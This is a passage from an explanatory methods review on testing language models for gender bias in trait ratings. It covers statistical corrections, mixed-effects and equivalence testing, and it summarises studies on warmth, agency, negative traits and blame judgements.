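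*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) still uses the prior-corrected score for fill-in-the-blank models. Today's assistants predict text from left to right, so a tester usually gives the gender first and reads the probability of the trait word that follows. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) adapted the correction to such models by dividing an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short neutral prompt. Without this correction, a common wording can score higher than a better answer. They note that GPT-3 correctly picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switches to "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

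In a trait test, the corrected score for "kind" would be

log P("kind" after "The average woman is") − log P("kind" after "The average person is")

The second term drops out when the tester subtracts the score for men, as the baseline did above. This leaves the logarithm of a ratio, which deals with the rarity problem from the choice of traits. If "kind" and "unctuous" are each one and a half times as likely for women, each contributes 0.41, however rare "unctuous" is. Dividing by the probability under the neutral prompt matters when the tester wants to know which traits are most typical of women, because common compliments would otherwise top the list for everyone. This correction doesn't always help. When Holtzman and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice questions, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on one test but fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on another.

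A newer method estimates a model's lean from many questions at once. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use questions that all have the same possible answers, such as male, female and unknown. For each question they take the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "male" and "unknown", and likewise for "female". They treat each log ratio as a sum:

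log ratio = lean shared by all questions + evidence in this question + noise

When the questions contain no evidence about gender, the estimated lean is close to the plain average of the log ratios, and the method also gives an uncertainty range. As a check, Cheng and colleagues gave small models strings of random letters and asked how far each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. No answer was better than another, but each model had its own stable preferences. A tester could apply the method to traits by estimating the lean separately for good and bad ones and comparing the two. However, the researcher has to supply the evidence term, and any mistake in it distorts the estimated lean.

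All of these methods need word probabilities, but *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) cites research suggesting that such probabilities may not represent how a model behaves in use. Testers should therefore compare some of them with sampled answers.

Free descriptions need their own correction, because a word that appears three times for women and never for men has an infinite ratio. Adding five imaginary uses to each side turns 3 and 0 into 8 and 5, with a log ratio of 0.47. Mickel and colleagues used a refined version that bases the imaginary counts on general English as well as the models' own text, because an earlier method tended to flag words like "the" as typical of one group.

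### Six traits and several answers

In this invented example, a tester has read the probability of "yes" for six traits and three targets.

| Trait | Woman | Man | Person | Woman − man | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.07 | +0.71 |
| honest | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| assertive | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| ambitious | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | −0.08 | −0.35 |
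| arrogant | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| moody | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | +0.03 | +0.22 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we give every good trait a valence of +1 and every bad trait a valence of −1. The tester can summarise the results in several reasonable ways. Figures above zero favour women.

| Summary | Raw | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four positive traits | −0.030 | +0.01 |
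| Mean of the positive traits minus mean of the negative traits | +0.015 | +0.37 |
| Mean over all six traits, with the signs of the negative ones reversed | −0.005 | +0.13 |

Men lead by 0.03 on the raw mean of the positive traits, but women lead by about 0.01 on log-odds, because log-odds give more weight to differences near the ceiling, such as those on "kind" and "honest". Including the negative traits puts women ahead by 0.015 in raw terms, since the model calls men arrogant more than twice as often as women. But that figure gives the two negative traits as much total weight as the four positive ones. If all six traits count equally, as they do in an expectancy-value score with these valences, men lead by 0.005.

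None of these calculations contains an error, so a tester who saw them all could report whichever result they preferred. The figures for separate traits are much harder to misread. "Kind" and "honest" favour women by an average of 0.52 in log-odds, and "assertive" and "ambitious" favour men by 0.50. The total is near zero because these two large differences cancel. "Arrogant" goes mostly to men and "moody" slightly more to women. A report should give these figures along with the total, and the tester should choose the formula for the total before seeing any answers.

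The "person" column gives the baseline for each trait. For "arrogant", women are about as far below the baseline as men are above it. For "moody", both are above it, which the gap between women and men alone would not show. This model assigns that trait more often when the prompt mentions either gender.

### Traits and wordings as the units

The four positive traits are also too few to establish much. Their log-odds differences vary so much that, if the traits were a random sample of all positive traits, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −0.97 to +1.00.

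Wordings add uncertainty of their own. The gap for one trait in one wording is the sum of four parts:

gap = average gap + deviation of this trait + deviation of this wording + remainder

The remainder includes the random variation between runs. More runs shrink only that, while more traits and more wordings shrink the other deviations. Suppose the gap varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between traits, 3 between wordings, 4 between particular combinations of trait and wording, and 20 between single runs. The standard error of the average gap is then:

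| Traits | Wordings | Runs of each | Pairs of answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 | 1,600 | 1.6 |

Ten times as many runs barely reduce the standard error, while four times as many traits reduce it by more than a third, even with fewer answers in total. Treating the 20,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.16, which is about 15 times too small and would make almost any gap look significant. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on this kind of planning for a different task, in which models rate how appropriate language learners' wording is.

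#### The mixed-effects model

A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that estimates both the average gap and how much individual traits and wordings deviate from it. These deviations are its *random effects*, since the analysis treats the traits and wordings as samples from larger sets. The average gaps for good and bad communal, agentic and competence traits are its *fixed effects*, the figures the tester wants to report.

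*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) provides the closest method to follow. It calculates prior-corrected scores for seven fill-in-the-blank models, using 94 pairs of gendered words and six sentence frames, with random effects for the frame and the trait. The scores depended heavily on wording. For the traits the paper groups under empathy, BERT-large favoured men by 2.49 in plain sentences such as "my mother is cautious", but by only 0.07 in sentences that included the word "personality".

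Shrestha and colleagues' results also show why a test needs negative traits. With positive traits alone, RoBERTa-large's gap in favour of women was 1.00 on serenity and 0.76 on extroversion. When they added the opposites of those traits and reversed their signs, the gaps fell to 0.08 and 0.07, so the model must have associated the negative traits more strongly with women too. If they had tested only positive traits, a general lean toward female words would have looked like a favourable view of women.

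Their analysis lets each trait have its own overall level but assumes that the gender gap is the same for every trait in a group, an assumption a new test can avoid. If the gap varies from trait to trait, the interval around the average gap will be too narrow. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), on models that mark pupils' short answers, finds that such simple random effects can lead to overly optimistic conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that when several models answer the same questions, the analysis needs an effect for each question as well as for each group of questions.

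The easiest solution is to subtract men from women first, separately for each trait and wording, and analyse the differences. A random effect for trait then directly describes how much the *gap* varies between traits. With the widely used R package lme4, the tester would write

difference ~ cell + (1 | trait) + (1 | wording)

where "cell" is the combination of content and valence.

Resampling is an alternative that requires fewer assumptions. The tester draws traits at random with replacement within each cell, draws wordings the same way, recalculates the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps is an approximate 95% interval. Neither method works well with only three or four wordings, because that is too few to estimate how much results vary between wordings.

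A tester may only want to know how a model does on a specific list of traits, such as the 17 that people rated in *Moral Goodness is Gendered*. The analysis can then treat the traits as fixed, which gives a narrower interval, but the conclusion applies only to that list.

### Why a model's *d* is not a human *d*

Cohen's *d* divides a gap by the spread of the answers, which can be close to zero when a tester repeats one prompt.

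Bolzoni and Capraro's ratings show how misleading a standardized effect size can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated abuse of a man 7 in all 50 runs and abuse of a woman 1.48 on average. The t statistic was 35, equivalent to a *d* of about 7, which is almost never seen in research on people. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reports values above 30 from three nearly identical runs and warns against interpreting them as conventional effect sizes.

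The more ordinary-looking values of *d* are easier to misuse because similar values can represent gaps of very different sizes. Claude Fable 5 rated torture of a man 5.10 and torture of a woman 5.00, for a *d* of about 0.47. People's ratings of the moral goodness of the average woman or man gave a similar *d* of 0.50. But the human gap was 8.5 points out of 100, while the model's was equivalent to 1.7 points out of 100. The two questions differ, so these figures don't show whether the model is more or less biased than people.

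Log-odds differences, like points out of 100, don't depend on the spread between runs. A tester can express a model's gap in human standard deviations by dividing it by the standard deviation from a matching human study. Study 2b of *Moral Goodness is Gendered* found a gap of 11.5 points and a *d* of 0.76, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. A model with a gap of 6 points on the same traits would score 0.4. Reporting how many traits favour each gender also helps, since an average gap of 6 points could come from most of the traits or from only two.

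A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference either, although some studies use it that way. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), on hiring decisions, builds its bias score from inverted p-values, so the score can rise just because the researchers collect more answers. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* ranks models by the share of traits with a difference at p < .001. Each of its image sets has about 500 pictures of each gender. If the probability of "yes" varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average gap of about 0.01 between genders would count as bias, and with more pictures, an even smaller gap would count. The study also plots the average difference for individual traits, which better shows how much a model favours one gender.

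### Before reporting "no gap"

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the sample was too small. To conclude that a model has no gap large enough to matter, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a *margin*, the smallest gap that would matter. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin on either side of zero.

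Suppose the tester decides that 3 points out of 100 would matter, which is about a quarter of the human gap on moral traits.

| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.8 to +2.8 | Any gap is smaller than 3 points |
| +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.5 | Inconclusive |
| +2.0 | +1.1 to +2.9 | Women are ahead, but by less than 3 points |
| +6.0 | +4.0 to +8.0 | Women are ahead by more than 3 points |

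The margin also determines how many traits the test needs. With the 20 traits in the earlier calculation, the 90% interval extends about 4 points on each side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside a 3-point margin. With 80 traits it extends about 2.6 points, and the model could pass only if its estimated gap was very close to zero.

The tester must choose the margin in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) did this when testing whether eight high-scoring models performed equally well. It set a margin of 5 percentage points, repeated the analysis with 3 and 7, and used the averages for 62 questions as its data instead of single runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates its margins from the results, and correctly says that they only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence.

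*Relative Bias* (2025) sets its margin by how much a group of comparison models differ from one another, and tests whether the model being evaluated falls outside that range. This can identify an unusual model, but it can't show that a model treats women and men alike. If all the comparison models favoured women by 10 points, a model that did the same would pass.

Each group of traits needs its own equivalence test. In the six-trait example, the log-odds total for the positive traits is almost exactly zero. With the same pattern, a large enough test would show that the total is equivalent to zero, even though the model would still be treating women and men very differently.

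### Many models and many traits

A study of 10 models and 40 traits involves 400 comparisons. If no model had any gap, about 20 of those comparisons would still come out significant at the 5% level. Of the two common corrections, *Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false positive, while the *Benjamini-Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false positives among the results that stay significant.

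The choice of correction method can change what a study reports. In another part of their study, Bolzoni and Capraro had each model guess a child's gender from short phrases, such as one about a favourite doll. They averaged ten runs for each phrase and compared the averages, which correctly treats the phrase as the unit of analysis. Five of the ten models treated feminine and masculine phrases differently, with p-values of .001, .003, .008, .008 and .034. Holm's method would keep only the two smallest, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method would keep four. Neither would keep the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the p-value of .034.

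Comparing models requires a separate test. A significant gap of 5 points in one model and a nonsignificant gap of 4 in another are not evidence that the models differ. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 tests. Researchers often correct for these multiple comparisons with Tukey's adjustment, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* notes that the adjustment controls false positives only approximately in a mixed-effects model.

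### A checklist for published claims

A reader can judge most claims that a model favours women, or that it doesn't, by looking for answers to these questions:

- Does the study include negative traits, and does it report communal, agentic and competence traits separately?
- Does it give the "yes" rates for women and men, so that readers can see which traits are near 0% or 100%?
- If it says that women get a bonus or men a penalty, what is the baseline, and did anyone check whether the model treats "a person" as a man or a woman?
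- How many traits and wordings did it use, and does the interval allow for variation in both?
- Does it state the size of the gap in points or log-odds, or only a p-value, a count of significant traits or a *d* from repeated runs?
- If it reports no gap, how large a gap did it rule out, and did the researchers set that margin beforehand?
- How many models, traits and formulas did the researchers try, and did they correct for the number of tests?
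- How did it count refusals and other no-difference answers?

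## What trait tests of models have found

No published test appears to have used Eagly and Mladinic's full procedure on a current frontier model. Such a test would need good and bad traits of several kinds, a separate measure of valence, and overall ratings of women and men to compare with the trait scores. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* that the effect has had "little direct study" in language models.

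Each existing test covers part of the question. The tests consistently show that models describe women as warmer than men, but their results on agency and competence are mixed. The best evidence on bad traits comes from photographs and from models that are about two years old.

### Good and bad traits in photographs

The fullest test of good and bad traits is in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, from October 2024, where models answer questions about the person in a picture. It covers 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters, from families such as LLaVA, InternVL2 and Bunny. The researchers took 1,000 photographs of adults from each of five image sets, half of them showing women, and balanced them by ethnicity where the sets had labels for it. They might ask a model whether the person is humble, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as lettered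 options in varying order.

The 20 traits were ten good and ten bad adjectives. The researchers started from the list that Kurita and colleagues used on BERT, kept the words that ChatGPT also gave as common descriptions of people, and chose the most frequent ones. This avoids rare insults, but no panel rated how good or bad each word is. The study also doesn't separate communal, agentic and competence traits. The good traits it discusses are friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous, passionate, humble, wise and loyal. None is a plainly agentic virtue such as "assertive" or "ambitious", the kind that models would be most likely to attribute more to men.

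For each trait, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for women's and men's photographs. They report that more than 65% of the traits differed significantly in every model, reaching 95% in Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA. But an appendix shows only about 15% for the small MobileVLM-1.7B.

According to the abstract, the models tend to attribute more positive traits to women. In the results section, the researchers are more cautious. They describe a clear tendency to associate negative traits with men, but say that the positive traits do not all go to one gender. When they ranked the traits by average gap, the ten nearest the male end were eight negative traits (irritable, stubborn, arrogant, moody, greedy, lazy, unreliable and selfish) plus humble and wise. The five nearest the female end were all positive (friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous and passionate).

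Good traits mostly leaned toward women while bad ones leaned toward men, so this pattern differs from the general lean toward female words that Shrestha and colleagues found in RoBERTa-large.

#### Adjectives that writers use more for one gender

A second test checked whether the result came from the words themselves. An earlier analysis of a large body of text had identified adjectives that writers use more often with female or with male nouns. The researchers tested the same models on 24 of these adjectives, six of each kind.

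| Adjectives | Consistently to women | Consistently to men | No consistent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, more common for women | 6 (such as gentle, pleasant) | 0 | 0 |
| Good, more common for men | 2 (brave, courteous) | 1 (powerful) | 3 (rational, responsible, adventurous) |
| Bad, more common for women | 0 | 4 (sullen, weird, notorious, awful) | 2 (hysterical, haughty) |
| Bad, more common for men | 0 | 5 (such as brutal, dumb) | 1 (unjust) |

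The models assigned "sullen" and "awful" to men, although writers use both words more for women. The four adjectives that leaned most strongly toward men were all negative words that writers use more for women. For negative traits, whether a word was good or bad therefore mattered much more than which gender it usually describes. For positive traits, usual usage mattered too, since women received all six of the words typical of women but only two of the six typical of men.

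Facial expressions in the photographs could also explain some of the results. The researchers removed pictures that suggested a job, but they don't mention matching the women's and men's expressions. If more of the women were smiling, a model could call women "friendly" and men "sullen" for that reason. Expression is a less plausible reason for "greedy" or "unfaithful".

#### "Unsure" answers and attempts to remove the gap

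A photograph can't show whether someone is greedy, but 12 of the 22 models chose "unsure" for fewer than 15% of all prompts, which also covered skills and jobs. Some of the larger models chose it more often, up to 57% of the time for InternVL2-26B. The gap is calculated from the probability of "yes" even when another option is more likely, so a model that usually answers "unsure" can still show a significant gap.

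The researchers also tried to remove the gap in five of the models. Telling a model not to judge people by their gender, race or other physical characteristics lowered the share of traits with a significant difference only from 86% to 80%. Retraining the models' language component lowered it to 38%, but scores on three of four general benchmarks fell by 14% to 24%. The retraining reduced the gap by pushing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" toward 50% each for every picture.

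### Warmth and empathy

Tests of text models have mostly used narrower trait lists. Many borrow the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that describes stereotypes by *warmth* (whether people think a group means well) and *competence* (whether they think it can act on its intentions). Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, put questions based on this theory to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2, and to 97 people. In one question, they asked for a rating from 1 to 5 of how well society thinks a word such as "kind" or "sincere" describes a group. All three models, like the people, gave women the highest warmth ratings of the seven groups, which included men.

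Because the question is about society's opinion, a model can answer accurately by reporting a stereotype that it would not itself apply. All 22 words used to rate the groups were positive, because the models generally refused to rate groups on negative ones. The ratings clearly show that women lead on warmth, but they can't show whether women or men get more negative traits. Llama 2 also declined so often to choose a single word for each group that the researchers left out its results for that task.

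Dai, Ma and Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes*, described 12 situations, such as a character trying to comfort people who are crying, and asked whether the character was more likely a man or a woman, without asking for society's view. Six models, including GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, answered the full set 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. The researchers gave the same questions to 626 people from China and Western countries. The models chose "woman" significantly more often than people did for all three kinds of empathy tested: feeling what others feel, attending to their feelings and acting to help.

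The study's title calls this amplification, but a forced choice is poor evidence of how strong a tendency is, especially when comparing models with people, because people disagree with each other and this keeps their average away from the extremes. The study's regression gives a difference of 0.43 in the proportion of "woman" answers, but that figure is not the average gap across languages and kinds of empathy, because the regression includes interactions.

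The tendency to attribute more positive traits to women was stronger in English than in Chinese, and stronger when the prompt gave the model a female identity. Among human raters, women also favour women more than men do, but in the model a single instruction produced the difference.

Longer descriptions show the same pattern. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compares how models that handle both images and text describe female and male characters in several types of relationship. Every model used a higher share of warmth words for the female characters. In one type of relationship, many of the female characters had only warmth words in their descriptions.

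#### Are models more stereotyped than people?

Abramski and colleagues found that people had the strongest gender stereotypes and Mistral the weakest, with Llama 3 and Claude Haiku in between, which is the opposite of Dai's result. They built networks of word associations from about 12,000 cue words, each presented 100 times. They then activated words such as "woman" and "father" in these networks and measured how much activation reached 25 adjectives typical of women and 25 typical of men.

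The difference in method could explain much of the conflict. Someone who responds to a cue with the first words that come to mind doesn't have to choose between a woman and a man, so their answers don't exaggerate a slight preference. The two studies also used different models. The comparison between the human network and Haiku's is uncertain too, because the human network connects each word to 26 others on average, while Haiku's connects each to only 8.

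Only two of the 25 female adjectives ("nagging" and "submissive") are clearly unflattering, compared with at least six of the male ones ("aggressive", "greedy", "hostile", "impulsive", "reckless" and "stubborn"). A model that followed these stereotypes closely would therefore also describe women more favorably overall, which makes stereotype and valence easy to confuse.

Abramski and colleagues measured valence for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation by testing whether a group's name activated words that people rate as pleasant. They didn't measure it for gender, but the models' associations are public, so another researcher could calculate it for "woman" and "man" without running the models again.

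### Moody men and emotional women

In the photographs, "moody" was associated more with men, contrary to a familiar stereotype of women. An early study of text models had a similar result. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave BERT and GPT-2 a standard personality questionnaire about people with common American names, 20 male and 20 female. For a statement such as "David ___ has excellent ideas", the model filled the blank with the most likely word in a range from "never" to "always". The researchers then calculated where each average score would rank among the scores of about a million people who had taken the questionnaire.

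| Trait | BERT, male names | BERT, female names | GPT-2, male names | GPT-2, female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extroversion | 31 | 35 | 50 | 42 |
| Agreeableness | 29 | 34 | 16 | 19 |
| Conscientiousness | 49 | 68 | 59 | 64 |
| Emotional stability | 47 | 56 | 35 | 43 |
| Openness | 39 | 39 | 33 | 28 |

The figures are percentiles, so 50 is the human median. In both models, female names scored higher than male names on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. In studies of how people describe themselves, women also score higher than men on the first two traits, but lower on emotional stability. Caron and Srivastava warn that 20 names for each gender are too few to establish a difference. The names may also have suggested different ages, and both models are now only of historical interest.

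The models repeated the familiar stereotype when Ostrow and Lopez asked for keywords that describe how society sees each group. "Emotional" was among the five most common keywords for women from all three models. One likely reason for the difference is that these prompts asked about a group's reputation, while the photograph and name tests asked about an individual. "Emotional" is also a milder word than "moody". Testers could reach opposite conclusions about nearly the same trait, depending on which question they used.

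### Agency and competence

All three models that Ostrow and Lopez tested gave men the highest competence ratings. This seems to conflict with American polls, where people who see a difference more often choose women for competence. But the study's competence words include confident, independent, competitive, assertive and decisive, which gender researchers such as Eagly would mostly call agentic. People choose men for those traits, so a combined average can favour men even if the model rates women as more intelligent. Separate results for the agentic words and the other competence words would settle the question, but the study doesn't report them.

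Separating competence from agency also helps explain the 22-model study's results on skills. The researchers asked the models whether the person in a photograph had each of 21 skills that are common in résumés. Only "lead" and "work under pressure" leaned consistently toward men. The skills that leaned most toward women were communicating effectively, maintaining consistency, multitasking, planning and following protocols. The researchers conclude that the models don't reproduce the usual division between agency and communion. However, most of these skills look more like competence than agency, and women's lead on them would fit the polls. The models also did not favour men for working independently, which this distinction doesn't explain.

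In *From Individuals to Interactions*, two small models gave the high-status role to men more often, while two somewhat larger ones assigned it more evenly. The study suggests that Gemini may go too far in avoiding stereotypes when power or competence is involved. If so, a model could stop describing men as more powerful but still describe women as warmer, which would widen the positivity gap in women's favour.

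The prompt can also determine the result for agency. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write career plans for students from short biographies that differed only in name and pronouns. A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, and the agency score is the share labelled agentic.

| Writer | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, told not to use stereotypes | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 (not significant) |
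| Llama, told to follow stereotypes | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Students without AI help | – | – | 0.117 |

Telling the model to follow stereotypes hardly changed the plans for men but halved the agency score for women. Neither prompt shows the model's default behavior, which is what a trait test should measure. The figure for students comes from only 40 essays and is barely significant, so it is weak evidence that people are more biased than the model with the neutral prompt.

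The classifier also limits what the scores can show about valence. It labels every sentence either agentic or communal, so a description with more warmth has less agency. Women's score of 0.288 means that most sentences about them concerned things like cooperation and care, not that the descriptions were less favourable.

### How flattering the free descriptions are

When models write their own lists of traits, the traits they give women and men may differ in topic but hardly at all in how positive they are. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 groups. They used dictionaries to sort the answers by topic and score their valence, or how positive or negative they were. ChatGPT's answers referred more often to sociability for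 women and to assertiveness for men. Nicolas and Caliskan describe the two groups as similar in valence, but their main results don't give a figure for the gap.

How often people mention a trait can differ from how highly they rate it. Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and equally competent, but when asked to describe them, they mostly mention a nurse's warmth and a doctor's competence. A count of warm words would therefore make nurses look warmer than the ratings do. The same could be true of women and men, so the higher share of warmth words in *From Individuals to Interactions* is weaker evidence than a rating would be.

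Chat models also list flattering traits for most groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average characteristic scored 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral, while the version of Llama 3 without chat training scored near zero. People in a comparable survey gave less positive descriptions. Ostrow and Lopez's lists show the same difference between people and models. People's most common words for women included "weak" and "insecure", and those for men included "aggressive". None of the three models had these words among its top five for either gender, though Llama 2 called women "vulnerable". If a model leaves out most negative traits, a list it writes freely can't show whether it would assign them more often to men.

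A test that asks for only five words may miss part of the difference between women and men, because ChatGPT uses sociability traits more for women and names them more often later in a list. Across all 87 groups, these traits made up 7.8% of its first answers and 17.5% of its fiftieth.

Nicolas and Caliskan also tested a link similar to the one Eagly and Mladinic studied between stereotypes and attitudes. They asked the models how positively they viewed each group and compared the answers with the valence of the listed traits. Valence explained between 24% and 29% of the variation between groups, and adding the traits' content raised this to between 34% and 53%. So a trait score captured only part of a model's overall rating of a group. These results cover many kinds of groups, from nurses to criminals, and the link could be weaker or stronger if only women and men were compared.

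### Ratings of whole people

The newest evidence comes from overall ratings of individuals, which show no clear preference for women. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read six employee profiles and rate how likeable each person seemed, from 1 to 7. Two profiles were written to be likeable, two mixed and two unlikeable. The models also rated versions with the gender changed, so that Dominic became Dominique. The original profiles averaged 4.22 and the swapped ones 4.21.

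That result can't show whether the models favour women, because the original and swapped sets of profiles each contained three men and three women. If a model added half a point to every woman's rating, both sets' averages would rise by a quarter of a point and the difference between them would stay the same. The study's main comparison for people, in which 198 participants rated one set or the other, has the same problem. The right calculation would subtract the rating of each profile's male version from the rating of its female version, and the published ratings should make that possible.

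A smaller test in the same study does compare men and women directly. The models rated a seventh profile, Alex Wilson's, three times with each set of pronouns. Alex scored 5.39 as "he", 5.28 as "she" and 5.32 as "they", and the differences were not significant. On a 100-point scale, the gap between "he" and "she" is 1.8 points in favour of the man. One mixed profile is too little to generalise from, and the study doesn't report how large a preference it could rule out.

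The profiles also contained a lot of other information. In the swapped set, the likeable people averaged 6.23 and the unlikeable ones 2.22, a difference about 36 times as large as the one between "he" and "she". The models' ratings of the two groups differed more than the human raters' did. Gender may affect a model's ratings more when the prompt gives no other information about a person, and have little effect when a profile describes how the person behaves. People's ratings also depend more on gender when they are told only that they are rating "the average woman".

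### Why the results differ

| What the test measures | Lean in models | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and empathy | Women | Ostrow and Lopez; Dai and colleagues; *From Individuals to Interactions* | Few or no bad traits |
| Agency | Men, or no significant difference | Ostrow and Lopez; Hossain and colleagues | Mixed with competence, or dependent on instructions |
| Competence | Unclear | Ostrow and Lopez; skills in the 22-model study | Lists define competence differently |
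| Bad traits | Men | The 22-model study | Facial expressions; older models |
| Valence of free descriptions | Little difference | Nicolas and Caliskan | Chat models avoid insults; no figure for the gap |
| Likeability of a described person | No clear lean | Mahmud and colleagues | One direct comparison |

A single model could produce most of these results if it rated women 10 points higher on warm traits and men 10 points higher on both agentic and bad traits. A list with equal numbers of warm and agentic traits would give a positivity gap of zero, much like the free descriptions. If the tester replaced the agentic traits with bad ones, women would lead by 10 points, as they tended to in the photographs. A detailed profile might then remove the gap, because the model would have better information.

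The tests on bad traits are most worth repeating, because without them the evidence for a positivity gap mainly shows that models describe women as warm. A tester could ask a current text model how well the 24 gendered adjectives, plus agentic virtues such as "ambitious", describe "the average woman" and "the average man". If the model still applied words like "sullen" and "awful" mostly to men, facial expressions could not be the reason.

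## Whether a favourable trait score goes with favourable judgements

A trait score describes women and men in general. It matters more if it predicts how a model treats a particular woman or man, but research on people gives some reason to doubt that it does. In 1968 the psychologist Philip Goldberg asked female college students to rate a set of articles. Some saw an article under the name John T. McKay and others saw it under Joan T. McKay, and the students tended to rate it higher under John's name. Many researchers repeated the experiment with other kinds of work and got mixed results. In 1989 Janet Swim and colleagues pooled those results and found an average difference in men's favour of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

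Eagly and Mladinic discussed such experiments in their 1994 review because the results don't fit easily with the women-are-wonderful effect. If people think better of women than of men, Joan's article should get the higher mark. Both findings can be true if a judgement depends mainly on the traits that matter for it. A reader who thinks women are kinder has no reason to think they write better articles about law.

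The same may be true of a model. If it rates women higher on warmth and men higher on agency, it might favour women when deciding who behaved badly, and men when setting a manager's pay.

### Blame in 11,270 conflicts

Sharma and colleagues tested how language models assign blame, using posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They kept 11,270 posts that involved one other person, stated both people's genders and produced at least 70% agreement among readers. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post for all four gender combinations of writer and other person, changing only the words that mark gender. GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 32B and a 32B DeepSeek model judged every version.

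In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the rent and the debt. When both partners are men, all four models say the narrator is not at fault. When the narrator is a man and the partner is a woman, three of the four blame him. Llama cites the narrator's sensible concern about money in the first case and his disregard for his partner's educational goals in the second.

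A changed verdict counts as favouring women if a male narrator is blamed and a female narrator is not, or if the narrator is blamed only when the other party is a woman.

| Model | Comparisons in which the verdict changed | Share of changes favouring women | Net shift toward women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 |
| Llama | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 |
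| Qwen | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 |

The last two columns look very different because they divide by different totals. GPT-5 mini's verdict stayed the same in 40,237 of 45,065 comparisons. Of the 4,828 changes, 3,502 (73%) favoured women and 1,326 favoured men. The difference of 2,176 is only 4.8% of all comparisons.

Some verdicts would have changed even if the posts had not been rewritten. The researchers checked this by running each version of 150 posts five times. Between 90% and 93% of GPT-5 mini's runs matched the majority verdict for the same text, which implies that two runs of an identical post would disagree roughly 10% to 20% of the time. Its verdicts differed between genders about as often or less often, so many of those changes may be random. Random changes should favour women and men equally often, so they cancel out in the net shift but pull the 73% toward 50%. The net shift is therefore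 the better guide to how much gender matters.

#### The other party's gender matters more

Most of the shift comes from the person whom the model is not judging.

| Model | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Net shift, narrator | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman | Net shift, other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | × 0.74 | 0.9 | × 3.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | 1.6 | × 9.2 | 8.1 |
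| Llama | × 0.48 | 1.0 | × 8.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen | × 0.91 | 1.1 | × 2.7 | 9.4 |

A female narrator has 9% to 52% lower odds of blame than a male one. If the other party is a woman, the narrator's odds of blame are 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. These ratios seem very large next to net shifts of a few points. Qwen has the smallest ratio for the other party but the largest shift.

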